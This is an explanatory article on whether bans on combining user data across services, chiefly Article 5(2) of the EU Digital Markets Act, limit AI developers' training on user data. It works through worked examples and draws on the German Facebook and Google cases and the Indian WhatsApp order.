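# Bans on combining user data across services as a model for limiting AI training

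## How user data from several products reaches one model

A ban on combining user data across services stops a company from joining a person's data from one of its products with their data from another, unless that person agrees. The European Union has had such a ban since 2022, in Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act. Such bans matter for artificial intelligence because developers now train their models partly on what their own users type, upload and search for, and some developers can collect this data from a dozen or more services.

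The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU regulation that imposes fixed duties on a few very large platform companies. The European Commission designates these companies as "gatekeepers" for services such as search engines, social networks and operating systems. A gatekeeper that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover, according to *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, an overview by the law firm WilmerHale.

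### Developers and their products

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. Users reach the model through products built around it, such as a chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) or a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on the user's instructions. Developers also sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies send requests to the model from their own software.

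Some developers ran large businesses long before chatbots. Google has a search engine, maps, email and YouTube; Microsoft has the search engine Bing; Meta has Facebook and Instagram. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policy documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. The researchers marked Google, Meta and Microsoft as also training on data from their other platforms, though the paper's abstract gives the number as four. Microsoft listed data from Bing, the news portal MSN and users' interactions with advertisements. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, and excluded private messages.

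### From collection to release

First, when a person signs in to a service and uses it, the company saves a record under their account. One Google setting, Search Services History, controls these records for Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. The records can include searches, AI-generated answers, uploaded images and voice recordings, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Google uses this history to tailor recommendations and advertisements, and to train generative models. Chatbots collect more revealing information than search terms. King and colleagues point out that a person who mentions an illness while asking for help will often explain how it came about.

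The developer then filters the data, removing the records of users who have opted out of training and, usually, those of business customers. It also removes duplicates, harmful material and low-quality text.

The next step is removing identifiers, which can mean de-linking or masking. De-linking separates a record from the account it came from. Google disconnects search history from the account before training on it. When a user rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic de-links the conversation from the user's ID and does not combine it with that user's other conversations, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Masking replaces names, addresses and numbers in the text with neutral labels. In April 2026, OpenAI released a masking tool, Privacy Filter, and demonstrated it on a short business email. The tool masked both correspondents' names, a launch date, a file number,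 an email address and a telephone number. It left the subject line and the mentions of a meeting that day and a revised timeline, so a colleague could probably still guess the author.

On a standard benchmark, the tool caught about 98% of the marked personal information, but OpenAI warns that it is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss unusual identifiers. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from chat records that contract workers were reviewing for Meta.

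In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment, or token. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the text for that model came to more than 10 trillion tokens. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, but it can also include user data. Phiroze Parakh, a Google engineering director, testified that the company used search data to pretrain the model behind AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition*, a trade blog post, reports this testimony secondhand, quoting The Information. The post also quotes an internal email in which a Google employee expected search "signals" to help give authoritative pages more weight in training Gemini. Where such a signal is based on users'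 clicks, users influence the model even though nothing they wrote goes into it.

Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Some contain example conversations for the model to imitate. Others record people's preferences, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for producing answers like the preferred ones. Anthropic used "prompts and preference data" in this way for Claude Opus 5, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Rating an answer may add the whole conversation to the training data. At OpenAI, this can happen even if the user has otherwise opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

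In the last step, the developer releases one set of weights, or close variants of it, in many products. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six channels, including the Gemini chatbot, the AI mode of Google Search, a coding product and the interface for business customers. Whatever the model gained from chatbot conversations therefore also carries over to the coding product, and each product can collect data for the next model.

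Outsiders can see little of how user data from several products reaches one model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends that duty to every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. But the template calls for only "minimal information" on user data. In its summary, OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that model, but had trained it on interactions with other products such as ChatGPT and Codex. Developers need not disclose how much of this data they used or whether one person's records stayed together. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 such summaries. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C-minus and D for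 usefulness.

### One person, three services

Suppose Marta uses one company's search engine, map service and chatbot, always signed in. On Monday she searches for "knee pain on stairs". On Tuesday she looks up the route to an orthopaedic clinic. On Wednesday she has the chatbot draft a message asking her manager, whom she names, for three weeks off in March.

If the company joins the three records under her account, it has a *linked profile*. Anyone with access to it can tell that Marta has a bad knee, is probably waiting for an operation and will be away in March. The company can show her advertisements for knee braces. This is the clearest case of combination under the DMA.

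For *pooled data*, the company removes the account numbers and adds the three records to a training set with billions of others. Nothing in the set links the three to one person, and nobody can look Marta up in it. But each record keeps its content, so if masking left in the manager's name, a coworker who came across Wednesday's message might well recognise Marta.

*Aggregated data* would be a count: so many people in Marta's city searched for knee pain this week. She is in the number and has no line of her own. (A count of one, in a small village, would be another matter.)

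Training on the pooled set also changes the *model weights*, which are billions of numbers that each record shifts by tiny amounts. The weights mostly retain patterns that many records share, for instance that people with this complaint tend to see an orthopaedist. They contain no entry for Marta, although models sometimes memorise a passage, retaining it closely enough to reproduce it.

In January 2026 Google began to let people connect Gmail and Google Photos to its AI search, so that a hotel booking in someone's inbox can shape the travel suggestions that person sees, according to Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026). This is linked data, used to answer one person's question, but Google also trains models on these personalised interactions after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. A single training record can therefore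 contain material from two services before any pooling starts. Google advises people not to connect apps with confidential content they would not want used for training.

### Personal data and the grounds for using it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the DMA and covers anyone who processes personal data, whatever their size. Personal data is information relating to a person who is identified, or whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used, so de-linking alone does not take Wednesday's message outside the law. Anonymous data, from which nobody can be identified by such means, falls outside it. The definition of personal data therefore determines what the law covers. A proposal to change it, part of a European Commission reform package, is not under consideration for now, but the law professor Douwe Korff warns that attempts to revive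 it continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. The debate over AI training is mainly about two of them.

Consent means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous opt-in, so silence counts as a refusal. The user can withdraw consent later.

The legitimate interests ground lets a company use data without asking users for permission. The company has to identify a lawful interest, such as improving its product, and show that it needs the data for that purpose. It must also check that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The company makes this assessment itself, but a regulator or court can review it, and users can object. Health details like Marta's have stricter protection, and legitimate interests alone do not justify using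 them.

Under Article 5(2) of the DMA, a gatekeeper cannot rely on legitimate interests to combine data. If training on data from several services counts as combination, the gatekeeper must therefore ask its users first. Otherwise, it may be able to train on the data of everyone who has not objected.

### Why the default matters

Opt-in and opt-out give users the same two choices but differ in how they treat people who never choose, who are nearly everybody on most settings pages. If a service has a million users and, for illustration, 5% of them ever make a choice about training, the developer gets data from at most 50,000 people under opt-in and at least 950,000 under opt-out. The gap stays wide for any small percentage.

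Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) describes how some services train on user data only with permission, while others do so unless the user objects. Defaults can also apply a user's old choice to a new use. Euronews (2026) reported in July on the change that created Google's Search Services History, which users can opt out of. Google based the new setting on each person's earlier choice about saved activity, so it was on for people who had left the old setting on. The history can now include uploaded images and audio.

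At both OpenAI and Google, opting out of training applies to new activity. It does not remove earlier conversations or searches from a model already trained on them, so opting out later does less than opting out at the start. Google users who opt out must also stop saving their search history, because one setting controls both. Users cannot keep their history while refusing training, which bears on whether leaving the setting on is a free choice.

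Article 5(2) clearly covers Marta's linked profile. Her three records in a training set are a harder case, because the company has put them in one place without connecting them to each other. The questions are whether a ban on combining personal data covers such training and, if it does, whether it leaves out the counts, the finished weights and companies that are not gatekeepers.

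## What Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act forbids and allows

Article 5(2) contains four prohibitions, an exception for user consent, a limit on how often a gatekeeper may ask for that consent, and three GDPR grounds that remain available without consent. It does not mention AI or model training. The EU adopted the DMA in September 2022, and AI services reached the mass market only shortly after it entered into force, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a staff review of the regulation's first years. Whether the ban covers training on user data therefore depends on how one interprets rules that lawmakers wrote largely with advertising in mind.

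The Commission, which alone enforces the DMA, set out its interpretation in October 2025, in draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. It wrote them jointly with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Commission is responsible for interpreting the DMA and the Board for interpreting the GDPR, but the EU's courts can depart from both interpretations.

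### The four prohibitions

The duties apply to each core platform service that the Commission has listed in a company's designation decision (a "relevant" core platform service in the regulation's wording). In April 2026 there were 23 of these services, belonging to seven gatekeepers.

Point (a) concerns other companies' websites and apps. Many shops and news sites use a gatekeeper's advertising tools, and tracking code in their pages sends the gatekeeper data on what visitors do there. Without consent, the gatekeeper may not process this data to provide online advertising services. Because point (a) covers only that purpose, it would apply to a model that picks advertisements but not to a chatbot's model trained on the same data.

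Point (b) forbids a gatekeeper from combining personal data from the relevant core platform service with personal data from its other core platform services, any other service it provides or third-party services. The Commission and the EDPB give two examples in their draft. In one, a gatekeeper puts together a user's interests as recorded in several of its services. In the other, it adds the user's behaviour on third-party websites to the data it already has to personalise content. In both, the gatekeeper builds up a picture of one person. But the DMA does not define "combine", and for its meaning the draft refers only to the GDPR's long list of processing operations, which includes "alignment or combination".

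Point (c) forbids cross-use, which means taking personal data from a listed core platform service and using them in another service that the gatekeeper provides separately, or the reverse. The data do not have to be combined with other data. In the draft's example, another service makes a single use of what a person liked, viewed or spent time on in a core platform service. Suppose Marta likes several videos of cello music on a social network, and a music app from the same company opens with a cello playlist the next time she starts it. This is cross-use even if the app has no other data about her and stores nothing afterwards.

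The ban on combination in point (b) depends on whether data from two sources have been brought together. The ban on cross-use in point (c) depends on where the data came from and where the company uses them. Point (b) includes data from third parties, whereas point (c) covers only the gatekeeper's own services. Point (c) also has an exception for services that the gatekeeper does not provide separately, which point (b) lacks.

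Point (d) forbids a gatekeeper from signing a person in to its other services in order to combine data, unless the person consents. The gatekeeper needs this consent before the sign-in, not just before it combines any records. The draft's example is an operating system that automatically logs its user in to the company's other apps. This matters for training because an account ties a person's records together. A gatekeeper that signed all the users of its social network in to its chatbot could readily link their posts to their conversations.

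### Where the ban stops

Points (b) and (c) apply only when at least one of the services involved is a core platform service that the Commission has listed. Article 5(2) therefore does not stop two unlisted services from exchanging personal data or even building joint profiles.

A service of a kind the DMA names, such as messaging or email, counts as a core platform service under Article 5(2) only once the European Commission lists it. Until then it is one of the gatekeeper's "other services", and the ban covers its data when the gatekeeper combines them with data from a listed service or uses them in one. In the 2026 review, some respondents were still asking the Commission to designate Gmail, Hotmail and Apple's iMessage, as well as virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

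Article 5(2) also does not prohibit using data within a single service. In paragraph 21 of the draft, the Commission and the EDPB give the example of data that a service obtains directly from its interactions with a user and processes without any data from the gatekeeper's other services or from third parties. This covers a social network that trains its feed-ranking program on what people do in the feed. The network still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, but it can rely on legitimate interests.

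The ban therefore depends on where one service ends and another begins, and that boundary is easy to move for AI features. If a gatekeeper launches a chatbot as a separate app and trains it on posts from its social network, it uses the posts outside the service where people wrote them. If it builds the chatbot into the network and the European Commission accepts the result as one service, the same training stays within that service. Several respondents told the Commission that gatekeepers are integrating their own generative AI ever more deeply into their existing products. Doing so may put their training outside the ban, while a gatekeeper that keeps its products apart would need users' consent.

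Point (b) could also be read too broadly. Most pretraining data is web text, which is full of personal data from forums, news sites and other third-party services. Read literally, point (b) would cover almost any general-purpose model trained on data from a core platform service, because its training set would also contain personal data from third parties. Nothing in the draft suggests that the Commission wants this result. The literal reading holds only if records about different people can count as combined, which is the main open question about point (b).

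### The specific choice

The four prohibitions do not apply if the gatekeeper has presented the user with "the specific choice" and the user has consented.

The first condition, which is particular to the DMA, is that a person who refuses must get a less personalised but equivalent service. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, give the details (Council of the EU, 2022, text issued before final adoption). The gatekeeper must not make the service, or some of its functions, depend on consent. The alternative may be worse only where this follows directly from the missing data, and refusing must not be harder than agreeing. In its 2025 decision fining Meta, the Commission found that where the version for consenting users is free, the alternative should in principle be free as well.

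Lawmakers designed this rule for personalisation, where refusal visibly makes the advertisements or the feed less relevant. If Marta refuses to let a company train on her conversations, however, the chatbot she opens the next day is the same one everybody else has. That chatbot is the equivalent alternative, and a gatekeeper could hardly argue that it had to withhold a feature from her as a direct consequence of her refusal. If most people refuse, the next model may be somewhat worse for everyone, including those who agreed. The draft does not address this kind of loss, because the test compares the service for people who consent with the service for people who do not.

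Google uses a single setting to control both saving a person's searches and training on them. If Article 5(2) applied to training on search history, Google could keep that setting only by showing that it cannot save searches for the person's own use without also training on them, which would be hard to do.

### Consent, purpose by purpose

For the second condition, the DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent. The Commission and the EDPB conclude that a gatekeeper must provide a separate opt-in for each purpose. In paragraph 31 they list three purposes that need separate consent when a gatekeeper combines or cross-uses data: personalising content, personalising advertisements, and "service development". A user who agrees to a personalised feed has therefore not agreed to let the gatekeeper use the same data to build new products.

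In April 2022, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and other campaigners wrote to the EU's lawmakers about the near-final text, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy experts call for amendment of EU Digital Markets Act article* (2022). They warned that it lacked the words "specific processing purposes" and that gatekeepers would claim a single opt-in was enough for everything. The adopted text also lacks those words, but the two authorities still conclude that a single opt-in is not enough for everything, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and free.

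Still, "service development" is a broad label. It could mean testing a new menu or training a general-purpose model that the company then releases in several products. Under the draft, a consent request must describe its purpose precisely enough to show exactly what the user accepted or refused. A gatekeeper that asked for consent to "improve our services" and then trained a language model on the data would probably not meet that requirement, though neither authority has written about such a case.

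The remaining conditions are about the design of the request:

- Accepting and refusing must be equally easy, and the wording and colours of the screen must not push the user towards yes.
- Boxes that the gatekeeper has ticked in advance do not produce consent.
- Where the GDPR requires consent for the same purpose, the gatekeeper should put both requests into one screen.
- Sensitive data, such as Marta's messages about her knee, need a lawful exception of their own under the GDPR. If that exception is consent, it must be explicit.

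The authorities add that a gatekeeper's market position can undermine consent. People who see no realistic alternative to a service may not be consenting freely.

The European Commission has tracked responses to the consent screens that gatekeepers introduced to comply with Article 5(2). For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users withhold consent, and in some situations the refusal rate reaches 90%. These figures concern combining data for purposes such as advertising, and nobody has published comparable ones for AI training. Still, they show that an opt-in question that users must answer yields much more data than an opt-in hidden on a settings page, and much less than an opt-out.

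Alphabet lets users choose whether it may combine and cross-use their data across services, and Microsoft offers a less personalised LinkedIn. Apple and Booking.com have introduced no new consent screens because they consider that they already ask for consent to any data flows Article 5(2) covers. In the Commission's view, the regulation sets no target for how many people should agree or refuse. Respondents to the review complained about misleading or intimidating screens and wanted firmer enforcement, although few of them focused mainly on Article 5(2).

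### Asking again

After a user refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once within a year. According to the Commission and the EDPB, changing a few words does not make a request new if the processing and purpose are essentially the same.

The year starts when the user actively decides. A person who closes the window without answering has not consented, so the gatekeeper cannot use the data, but it may ask again within the limits of consumer law. For users who are not signed in, the gatekeeper should record a refusal in a cookie that contains only a flag shared by everyone who refused, not a unique identifier. If they delete the cookie or switch to another device, the gatekeeper may ask again.

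A yearly consent request is a modest burden when the data is used for advertising, since a person who gives in can withdraw and stop the profiling. Consent to training is harder to undo. If 10% of the people who have so far refused agree each year, about 41% of the original refusers will have agreed at least once after five rounds (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and the company may have trained on their data by then. Withdrawal stops further use, but the draft's chapter on Article 5(2) does not deal with models that have already learned from the data.

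### Services that belong together

Some services cannot work without data from another, so point (c) makes an exception for services that a gatekeeper provides together with a core platform service or in support of it. The gatekeeper needs no consent under the DMA to cross-use data between the two.

The Commission and the EDPB read this exception narrowly. The two services must have a close functional connection, such as that between a marketplace and the payment service that completes the purchase. The gatekeeper may cross-use only the data strictly necessary for the connected function, in line with what users reasonably expect, and may keep the data only as long as that function requires. Passing a buyer's name and address to the delivery service qualifies, and using a single search query to choose the advertisement beside the results may qualify too. The exception lifts only the DMA's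 requirement, so the company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, which could be performance of a contract or legitimate interests, and in more intrusive cases only consent.

A social network might let users press a button to have the company's chatbot summarise a long discussion. The chatbot needs the text of the discussion to write the summary, so sending it there could well fit the exception. Storing the discussion afterwards and training the next model on it does not fit, because the summary is already finished and required neither.

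A gatekeeper could object that point (c) contains no strict necessity test, and the recitals do not contain one either. If the company does not provide the services separately, the prohibition does not apply, whatever the amount of data. But without a necessity test, a gatekeeper could attach a chatbot to its social network, call it a supporting service and move all the network's data into it. The recitals also support the narrow reading, because they give the accumulation of data, and the barrier it raises for newcomers, as the reason for the whole provision. No EU court has yet ruled on the question.

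### Processing without consent

Gatekeepers can still rely on three GDPR grounds for processing covered by the four points: a legal obligation, a person's vital interests, and a task in the public interest. CIPL (2023), a privacy think tank, had asked for practical examples of what these grounds would allow. In the draft, the Commission and the EDPB give examples mainly for the first. A law may oblige a gatekeeper to combine data to secure its network or detect fraud. The gatekeeper must identify a basis in EU or national law and check how far the duty extends. The authorities expect the other two grounds to apply only in very limited scenarios, because gatekeepers are commercial businesses.

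A gatekeeper that uses one of these grounds must also prevent other uses of the data, for instance by storing them in a separate filing system. This limits what a developer can train on. Fraud teams, for example, hold some of the most thoroughly joined records in a company, with logins, payments and messages from many services side by side, but the legal duty that justified joining those records does not extend to training a model on them.

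### What the guidelines contain on AI

Legal commentators have read the draft as covering AI training. Their strongest support is paragraph 31, because training a model for a new product is a natural example of service development. The Commission and the EDPB also mention, in the chapter's opening, companies that use personal data to "develop, create, and improve" highly targeted services.

But the chapter on Article 5(2), which runs to some seventy paragraphs, never mentions AI or model training. Its examples are about advertisements, content, payments, deliveries and sign-ins. The authorities may have thought training too obvious to mention, or too contentious. The April 2026 review suggests it was too contentious. In it, the European Commission wrote that it will keep assessing how the consent requirement applies to gatekeepers' new separate services, "including any relevant AI services",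 so it probably had not yet settled the matter.

The final guidelines could clear this up. The consultation on the draft ran until 4 December 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). MLex's *Consultation feedback on DMA, GDPR interplay published by EU Commission, EDPB* (2026) reports that the authorities published more than 100 contributions in March 2026. The European Commission (2026) said that respondents broadly supported the project and that it expected to adopt the guidelines in the last quarter of the year. In May a spokesperson still gave the end of 2026 as the date, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

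No final version of the joint guidelines had appeared by early December, and *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026) does not list them among November's main changes in data regulation. The Commission and the EDPB both have to adopt the text, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*. The EDPB is also preparing guidelines with the Commission's AI Office on how the AI Act relates to data protection law, so the authorities could cover AI training there instead.

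### Six flows into training

Suppose a company called Ostrand runs a social network, an email service and a chatbot. The Commission has designated Ostrand as a gatekeeper and listed only the social network. Ostrand's users have one account for all three services, and none has consented to training. Ostrand considers six ways of using their personal data.

| Data and model | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
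| Posts train the model that orders the social network's own feed | Not caught | The data stay in the service that collected them |
| Emails and chatbot conversations, joined account by account, train the chatbot's model | Not caught | The Commission has listed neither service |
| Posts and chatbot conversations, joined account by account, train the chatbot's model | Caught | Combination, with a listed service on one side |
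| Records that Ostrand joined across all three services because a law obliges it to detect fraud later train the chatbot's model | Caught | The legal obligation covers detecting fraud and nothing further |
| Posts alone train the chatbot's model | Disputed | Cross-use, if training counts as using the posts "in" the chatbot |
| Posts and chatbot conversations, without account numbers, go into one training set for a model that runs in both services | Disputed | Combination, if the records need not concern the same person; the posts also raise the cross-use question |

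Article 5(2) lets Ostrand link emails to chatbot conversations, even though the combination is probably more revealing than anything people post on a social network. Only the GDPR and the rules on confidential communications restrict this linking. Ostrand would need consent to add the same emails to its social network profiles, because the ban depends on a service's position in the market, regardless of how private its contents are.

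The feed model falls outside the ban as long as Ostrand uses it only in the feed. If Ostrand also put the model's weights into the chatbot, it would be using people's posts to help run a separate service, and would be in the same position as if it had trained the chatbot on posts from the start.

On the disputed flow, Ostrand would argue that it used the posts in a training run, which is not a service to anybody, and that the chatbot itself runs on weights and does not look up posts. The argument has some force, since point (c) is about use in other *services*, but it is difficult to reconcile with paragraph 31. If data used to develop a service did not count as used in that service, a separate consent to service development would cover little. It would still cover some uses, such as testing a new layout on people who post a lot, so the paragraph does not decide the matter. On the present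 wording, the case for requiring consent is stronger.

In 2025 a court in Cologne read "combine" narrowly, as joining data about the same person. Under that reading, a pooled set without account numbers is not a combination. Ostrand would still have to deal with the rule on cross-use, which does not depend on joining data. If the posts alone need consent before they can train the chatbot, they still need it when mixed with millions of conversations.

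The result for the emails could change without any change to the law. Virtual assistants are already on the DMA's list of core platform services, and the European Commission is considering whether some AI services belong in that category. If it listed Ostrand's chatbot, combining emails with chatbot conversations would require consent. Under Article 5(2), the chatbot could still train on its own conversations without consent, just as the social network can on its posts.

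## Orders against single companies: Facebook, Google and WhatsApp

Article 5(2) applies one ban to every gatekeeper, but competition authorities have also restricted the combination of user data one company at a time. EU lawmakers drew on one of those cases, a German order against Facebook, when they wrote Article 5(2). The German authority later obtained commitments from Google, and India's competition authority barred WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. The wording differs from case to case, so one measure could cover an AI training run that another does not.

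### The German order against Facebook

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2019), announced on 7 February 2019 that Facebook could no longer make people agree to have their data combined as a condition of using the social network. Until then, everyone who signed up had to agree to let Facebook collect data about them outside the social network and add it to their account.

The order covers the company's other services, which at the time included Instagram, WhatsApp, the headset business Oculus and the picture-editing app Masquerade. It also covers other companies' websites and apps that contain Facebook's tools, such as the "Like" button, Facebook Login or an analytics service. If Marta had read about knee operations on a clinic's website with a "Like" button, data would have gone to Facebook as soon as the page opened, even if she never clicked it. The authority left out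 data that people produce on Facebook itself. It accepted that a social network funded by advertising has to process a lot of personal data, and that its users know this.

The authority acted under the general ban on abusing a dominant position in Section 19(1) of the German competition act (GWB), so it first had to show that Facebook was dominant. According to the Bundeskartellamt's case summary, *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019), Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of private social networks in Germany. That figure excludes YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and Facebook's own Instagram. The authority thought these services met different needs, but said the Facebook group would be far above the threshold for dominance even if they were included.

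Facebook charged its users nothing, so the authority objected to its terms instead of its price. It considered the terms exploitative because they took away people's control over their data. Users could not tell which data from which sources ended up in their profile, or foresee what one item would reveal when combined with the others. They also had no practical way to avoid this, since the people they wanted to reach were on Facebook. The authority also saw harm to competitors, because Facebook's data from a large number of sources made it harder for a new network to attract users and advertisers.

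The authority used the GDPR to decide whether the terms were unfair. It found that users had not consented freely, because they could not use Facebook if they refused. It rejected Facebook's argument that it needed the data to provide its service, because a company could then justify unlimited processing by designing its product around the data. It also found that Facebook's legitimate interests did not justify the processing, because users' interests outweighed them.

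The remedy required Facebook to ask users for consent to combine their data and barred it from excluding people who refused. Without consent, data from Instagram or WhatsApp had to stay with the service that had collected them. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called this "an internal divestiture of Facebook's data", using a term that usually refers to making a company sell off a business.

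The Bundeskartellamt (2019) said in a background paper that Facebook could also keep combining data without consent if it substantially restricted the processing. The options included using less data, narrowing the purposes, storing the data for a shorter time and anonymising them. Facebook had four months to propose a plan and twelve months to end the practice.

### The ruling in C-252/21

Facebook appealed at once. In August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order, and in June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the suspension. In March 2021 the Düsseldorf court referred several questions to the EU's highest court, including whether a competition authority may decide that a company has breached the GDPR.

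The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), issued on 4 July in case C-252/21, held that a competition authority may establish a breach of the GDPR, but only as a step towards finding an abuse of a dominant position. The court reasoned that access to personal data has become an important part of how digital companies compete, so competition authorities cannot ignore the rules on such data. A breach can be "a vital clue" that a dominant company is not competing by normal methods. The competition authority does not take over the work of the data protection authorities when it establishes a breach.

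The judges also held that a social network may link data from other services to its users' accounts without consent, on the ground that this is needed to perform its contract, only if the contract's main purpose would otherwise fail. That did not seem to be the case here, because people can use Facebook without Instagram and sign a separate agreement for each. The judges also held that users' interests outweigh a free social network's legitimate interest in personalised advertising, because users cannot reasonably expect it to process their data for that purpose without asking.

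The passage on "product improvement" is the most relevant to AI, because developers commonly describe training on user data as a way to improve their products. The judges left open the possibility that this interest could justify processing personal data. But they doubted that it could in Facebook's case, especially for children, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that users could not expect it.

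A developer could argue that its case is different. The judges were considering a company that tracked much of what people did online, which could make them feel continuously monitored. Training on pooled data without linking each person's records creates less of that feeling. But the scale would be just as large, and someone who wrote a post ten years ago could hardly have expected a company to train a language model on it.

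The judges held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is a factor in whether users agreed freely. They also considered it appropriate to let users consent separately to the use of data from Facebook and data from elsewhere. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need, and the company must then offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Facebook's parent company, Meta, later introduced a paid version without advertisements, and the European Commission fined it in 2025 over the choice it gave users.

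### How the case ended

The Düsseldorf court never ruled on the order itself. While the case was pending, Meta and the Bundeskartellamt negotiated how to carry it out, and the authority's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists the results. In Meta's Accounts Centre, users decide whether to connect services such as Facebook and Instagram, and they can keep them separate without a significant loss of quality. A "cookie" setting controls whether Meta combines a user's Facebook data with data from other companies' sites and apps. Users who refuse this can still use Facebook Login elsewhere. Meta also showed users who had previously agreed to the combination notices with links to the new options.

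Meta still combines usage data for security purposes, whatever a user has chosen, but only temporarily and for a period fixed in advance.

In October 2024 Meta withdrew its appeal, and the 2019 order became final, eight and a half years after the authority opened the case. The authority did not declare all its concerns resolved. The Bundeskartellamt's page *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook* explains that the authority judged the Accounts Centre by the standards of the 2019 order and that the DMA may be stricter.

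### What Article 5(2) took from the case

When the Bundeskartellamt closed the Facebook case, it said that Article 5(2) of the DMA "draws on the issues underlying" its decision. Both the order and point (b) of Article 5(2) cover data from the company's other services and from third parties. The order barred Facebook from excluding people who refused consent, and the DMA turned this rule into a requirement to offer users a specific choice. Neither text covers data that a service collects and uses for itself.

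Lawmakers also removed much of what had made the case slow. Once the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper, the ban applies, and the Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance, harm or a breach of the GDPR each time. A gatekeeper cannot avoid asking for consent by combining somewhat less data or storing it for a shorter time, as Facebook could have proposed in 2019. Lawmakers also added the ban on cross-use.

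This history can support a narrow reading of "combine". The German authority objected to detailed profiles of individual users, built by attaching data to their accounts, and one can argue that lawmakers meant the same thing when they wrote point (b). The Cologne court that ruled on Meta's AI training in 2025 drew on the Facebook case. But the order also aimed to keep a dominant company from gaining data that its competitors could not get, and a company can gain that advantage without building profiles.

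### Google's commitments

Germany also made such cases easier to bring. Section 19a, added to the competition act in 2021, covers companies "with paramount significance for competition across markets". Once the authority establishes that a company has this status, it can act against certain practices without proving dominance in a particular market. *The Appropriation of Article 5(2) DMA* (Ribera Martínez, 2023) describes the Google case as the first tangible enforcement of the new rules.

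The Bundeskartellamt had set out its objections in January 2023. It argued that Google's access to data from many services gave it a strategic advantage over other companies, and that Google had to give users enough choice over how it processed that data. Google responded by offering commitments, which are promises that an authority accepts instead of issuing a prohibition. The Bundeskartellamt (2023) announced them on 5 October 2023.

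Google promised to let users decide whether it may process their data across its services, and their consent has to meet the GDPR's standard. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google* describes the new options as applying when Google combines personal data from one service with personal data from others, and does not limit them to advertising or any other purpose.

The commitments also cover services that are not on the DMA's list. The best-known is Gmail. Slashdot's *Google Agrees To Reform Its Data Terms After German Antitrust Intervention*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, notes that the European Commission had just accepted Google's arguments for leaving Gmail off the list. Article 5(2) already requires consent when Google combines emails with search records, because Search is listed. The German commitments add most where neither service is listed. In the Ostrand example,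 the company could combine emails with chatbot conversations without consent under the DMA. A promise like Google's that covered both services would require Ostrand to ask first. Such a promise may not cover a chatbot that the company launches later.

The promise applies only in Germany, so a Gmail user in Lyon cannot rely on it.

### The Indian order against WhatsApp

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that provided for sharing user data with other Meta companies, and people had to accept it to keep using the service. On 18 November 2024 the Competition Commission of India (CCI) ruled that Meta had abused its dominance by exploiting users through unfair terms and by harming competitors, since it used WhatsApp's strength in messaging to protect Meta's advertising business. India had rarely held a company liable for both kinds of abuse at once, according to Wolters Kluwer's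 *Analysing CCI's Order on WhatsApp's 2021 Privacy Policy*. The CCI fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about 25 million dollars.

The CCI barred WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies or products for advertising for five years, even if users agreed. For non-advertising purposes "other than for providing WhatsApp services", WhatsApp could share data but could not make this a condition of using the app, according to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper. Users also had to be able to review and change their choice through a prominent tab in the settings, according to Mondaq's *Indian antitrust authority sanctions Meta's WhatsApp for privacy policy update*. After the five years, these rules on choice would apply to advertising as well.

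Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT). On 4 November 2025 the tribunal upheld the penalty and the finding that the terms were unfair, but it set aside the five-year ban and the finding that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its position in advertising. The tribunal had noted that WhatsApp is free and that such a ban might cause its business model to collapse, according to Storyboard18's *CCI slaps Rs 213 crore fine on Meta over WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024).

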